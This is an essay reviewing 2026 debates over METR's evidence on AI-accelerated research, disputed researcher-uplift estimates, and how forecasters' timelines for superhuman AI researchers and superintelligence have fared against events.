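Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the possible explanations for faster progress by tracing the feedback loop. More capable AI provides more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces more capable AI. If progress has sped up, at least one of these steps must be stronger than it seemed. Davidson thinks it is mainly the first step. The last step may also have contributed, because reinforcement learning made it easier to turn effort into progress.

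Davidson sees METR's findings as strong evidence that AI research will soon be automated, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He thinks labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of chips, which rules out the most pessimistic views about compute. A shortage could still become serious later. So the evidence that moved the forecast start of takeoff forward by years is much less informative about how long takeoff will last.

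### The case for a smaller update

Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but raises doubts about them in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. One doubt is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no additional help from AI.

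This objection also weakens Davidson's conclusion about bottlenecks. If Anthropic's researchers had unusually many chips, their progress doesn't show how far labour could go without that many chips.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers anywhere near as fast as they report. If AI made them seven times as fast, it would be rational for the company to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, before giving up its best models. The 98% figure assumes that making everyone seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many people, since one forty-ninth is about 2%. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's compute to keep using the latest AI. By the same reasoning, that implies an uplift of only about 1.3, which would speed up overall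 progress by 10% to 12%.

But OpenAI's researchers were comparing the latest AI with GPT-5.2, not with no AI. Their answers therefore leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3. Multiplying 1.24 from extra chips by about 1.11 from labour gives 1.38, which is close to METR's low figure but well short of a doubling. If METR's central estimate is right, Tadepalli's numbers leave about half of the acceleration unexplained.

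The objection that matters most for takeoff is that a SAR would have to learn from the real world before it could do everyone else's work and so become a TED-AI. METR's findings don't bear on this objection, because METR studied an AI company doing AI research. The forecasters' 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028 still depends on their model's assumption that much the same research process leads from a SAR to a TED-AI.

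Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He agrees with the direction of the update, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if unrestricted development produced nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He also thinks most of the updating should have come earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months.

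### How the methods have fared

Extrapolated trends were mostly too slow in 2026, even after forecasters had adjusted them upwards. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January the trend pointed to a 50% time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for recent acceleration. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so one doubling in the next ten months would be enough to reach 24. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. The figures Todd published in March 2025, which extended the trend to the end of 2026, also turned out too low.

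When Lifland adjusted his forecasts for unknown problems, he usually moved them later. In 2025 his model gave a date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder (SC), but he suspected that the model had flaws and moved the date to 2030. The model did have flaws, and in August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later he expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, which would make both dates too late and the model's date the closer one. Halstead made a similar adjustment in August, lowering the model's 70% chance of an automated coder (AC) by January 2030 to 60%.

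These adjustments were understandable, since the forecasters had recently found a series of errors that made their old model too fast and had reason to suspect more. But unknown errors can also make a model too slow, and a forecaster who always adds time for them will underestimate progress when it speeds up.

Kokotajlo's intuition has looked better than the model he followed instead. In December 2025, the new model's dates were later than his instincts suggested, but he decided that his instincts were probably wrong and mostly followed the model. By August his median for an AC was back in 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later clarified in *AI 2027* that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence at publication, although their medians were somewhat later.

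*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews an older forecast by Kokotajlo, the 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. The scenario correctly predicted that chatbots would give way to models that write notes to themselves and then to agents, and it was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. Its predictions about politics and culture mostly failed.

This is one person's good record, and it doesn't show that intuition is reliable in general. Lifland had the same evidence and worked on the same models, but his instincts pointed to later dates. Readers also know about Kokotajlo's early scenario partly because it did well. Company leaders, who rely on inside knowledge as well as instinct, predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. According to Todd, a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to eighteen.

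All these verdicts are provisional because they come from comparing forecasts with newer forecasts. If Tadepalli is right about Anthropic, Lifland's caution will seem much more justified in two years than it does now.

### Milestones still ahead

The SAR and the superintelligent AI researcher are still in the future, as are TED-AI and artificial superintelligence. The AC may be hard to recognise when it arrives, because its definition depends on which of two losses a company would prefer, and no company has to make that choice.

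The first test will come in February 2027, the filtered model's median date for a SAR, although missing a median is only weak evidence against a forecast. If there is still no SAR at the end of 2027, all three forecasters will look less accurate, and a continued absence at the end of 2028 would count more strongly against nearly everyone who updated in November. A pause could make these tests impossible, because the forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can.
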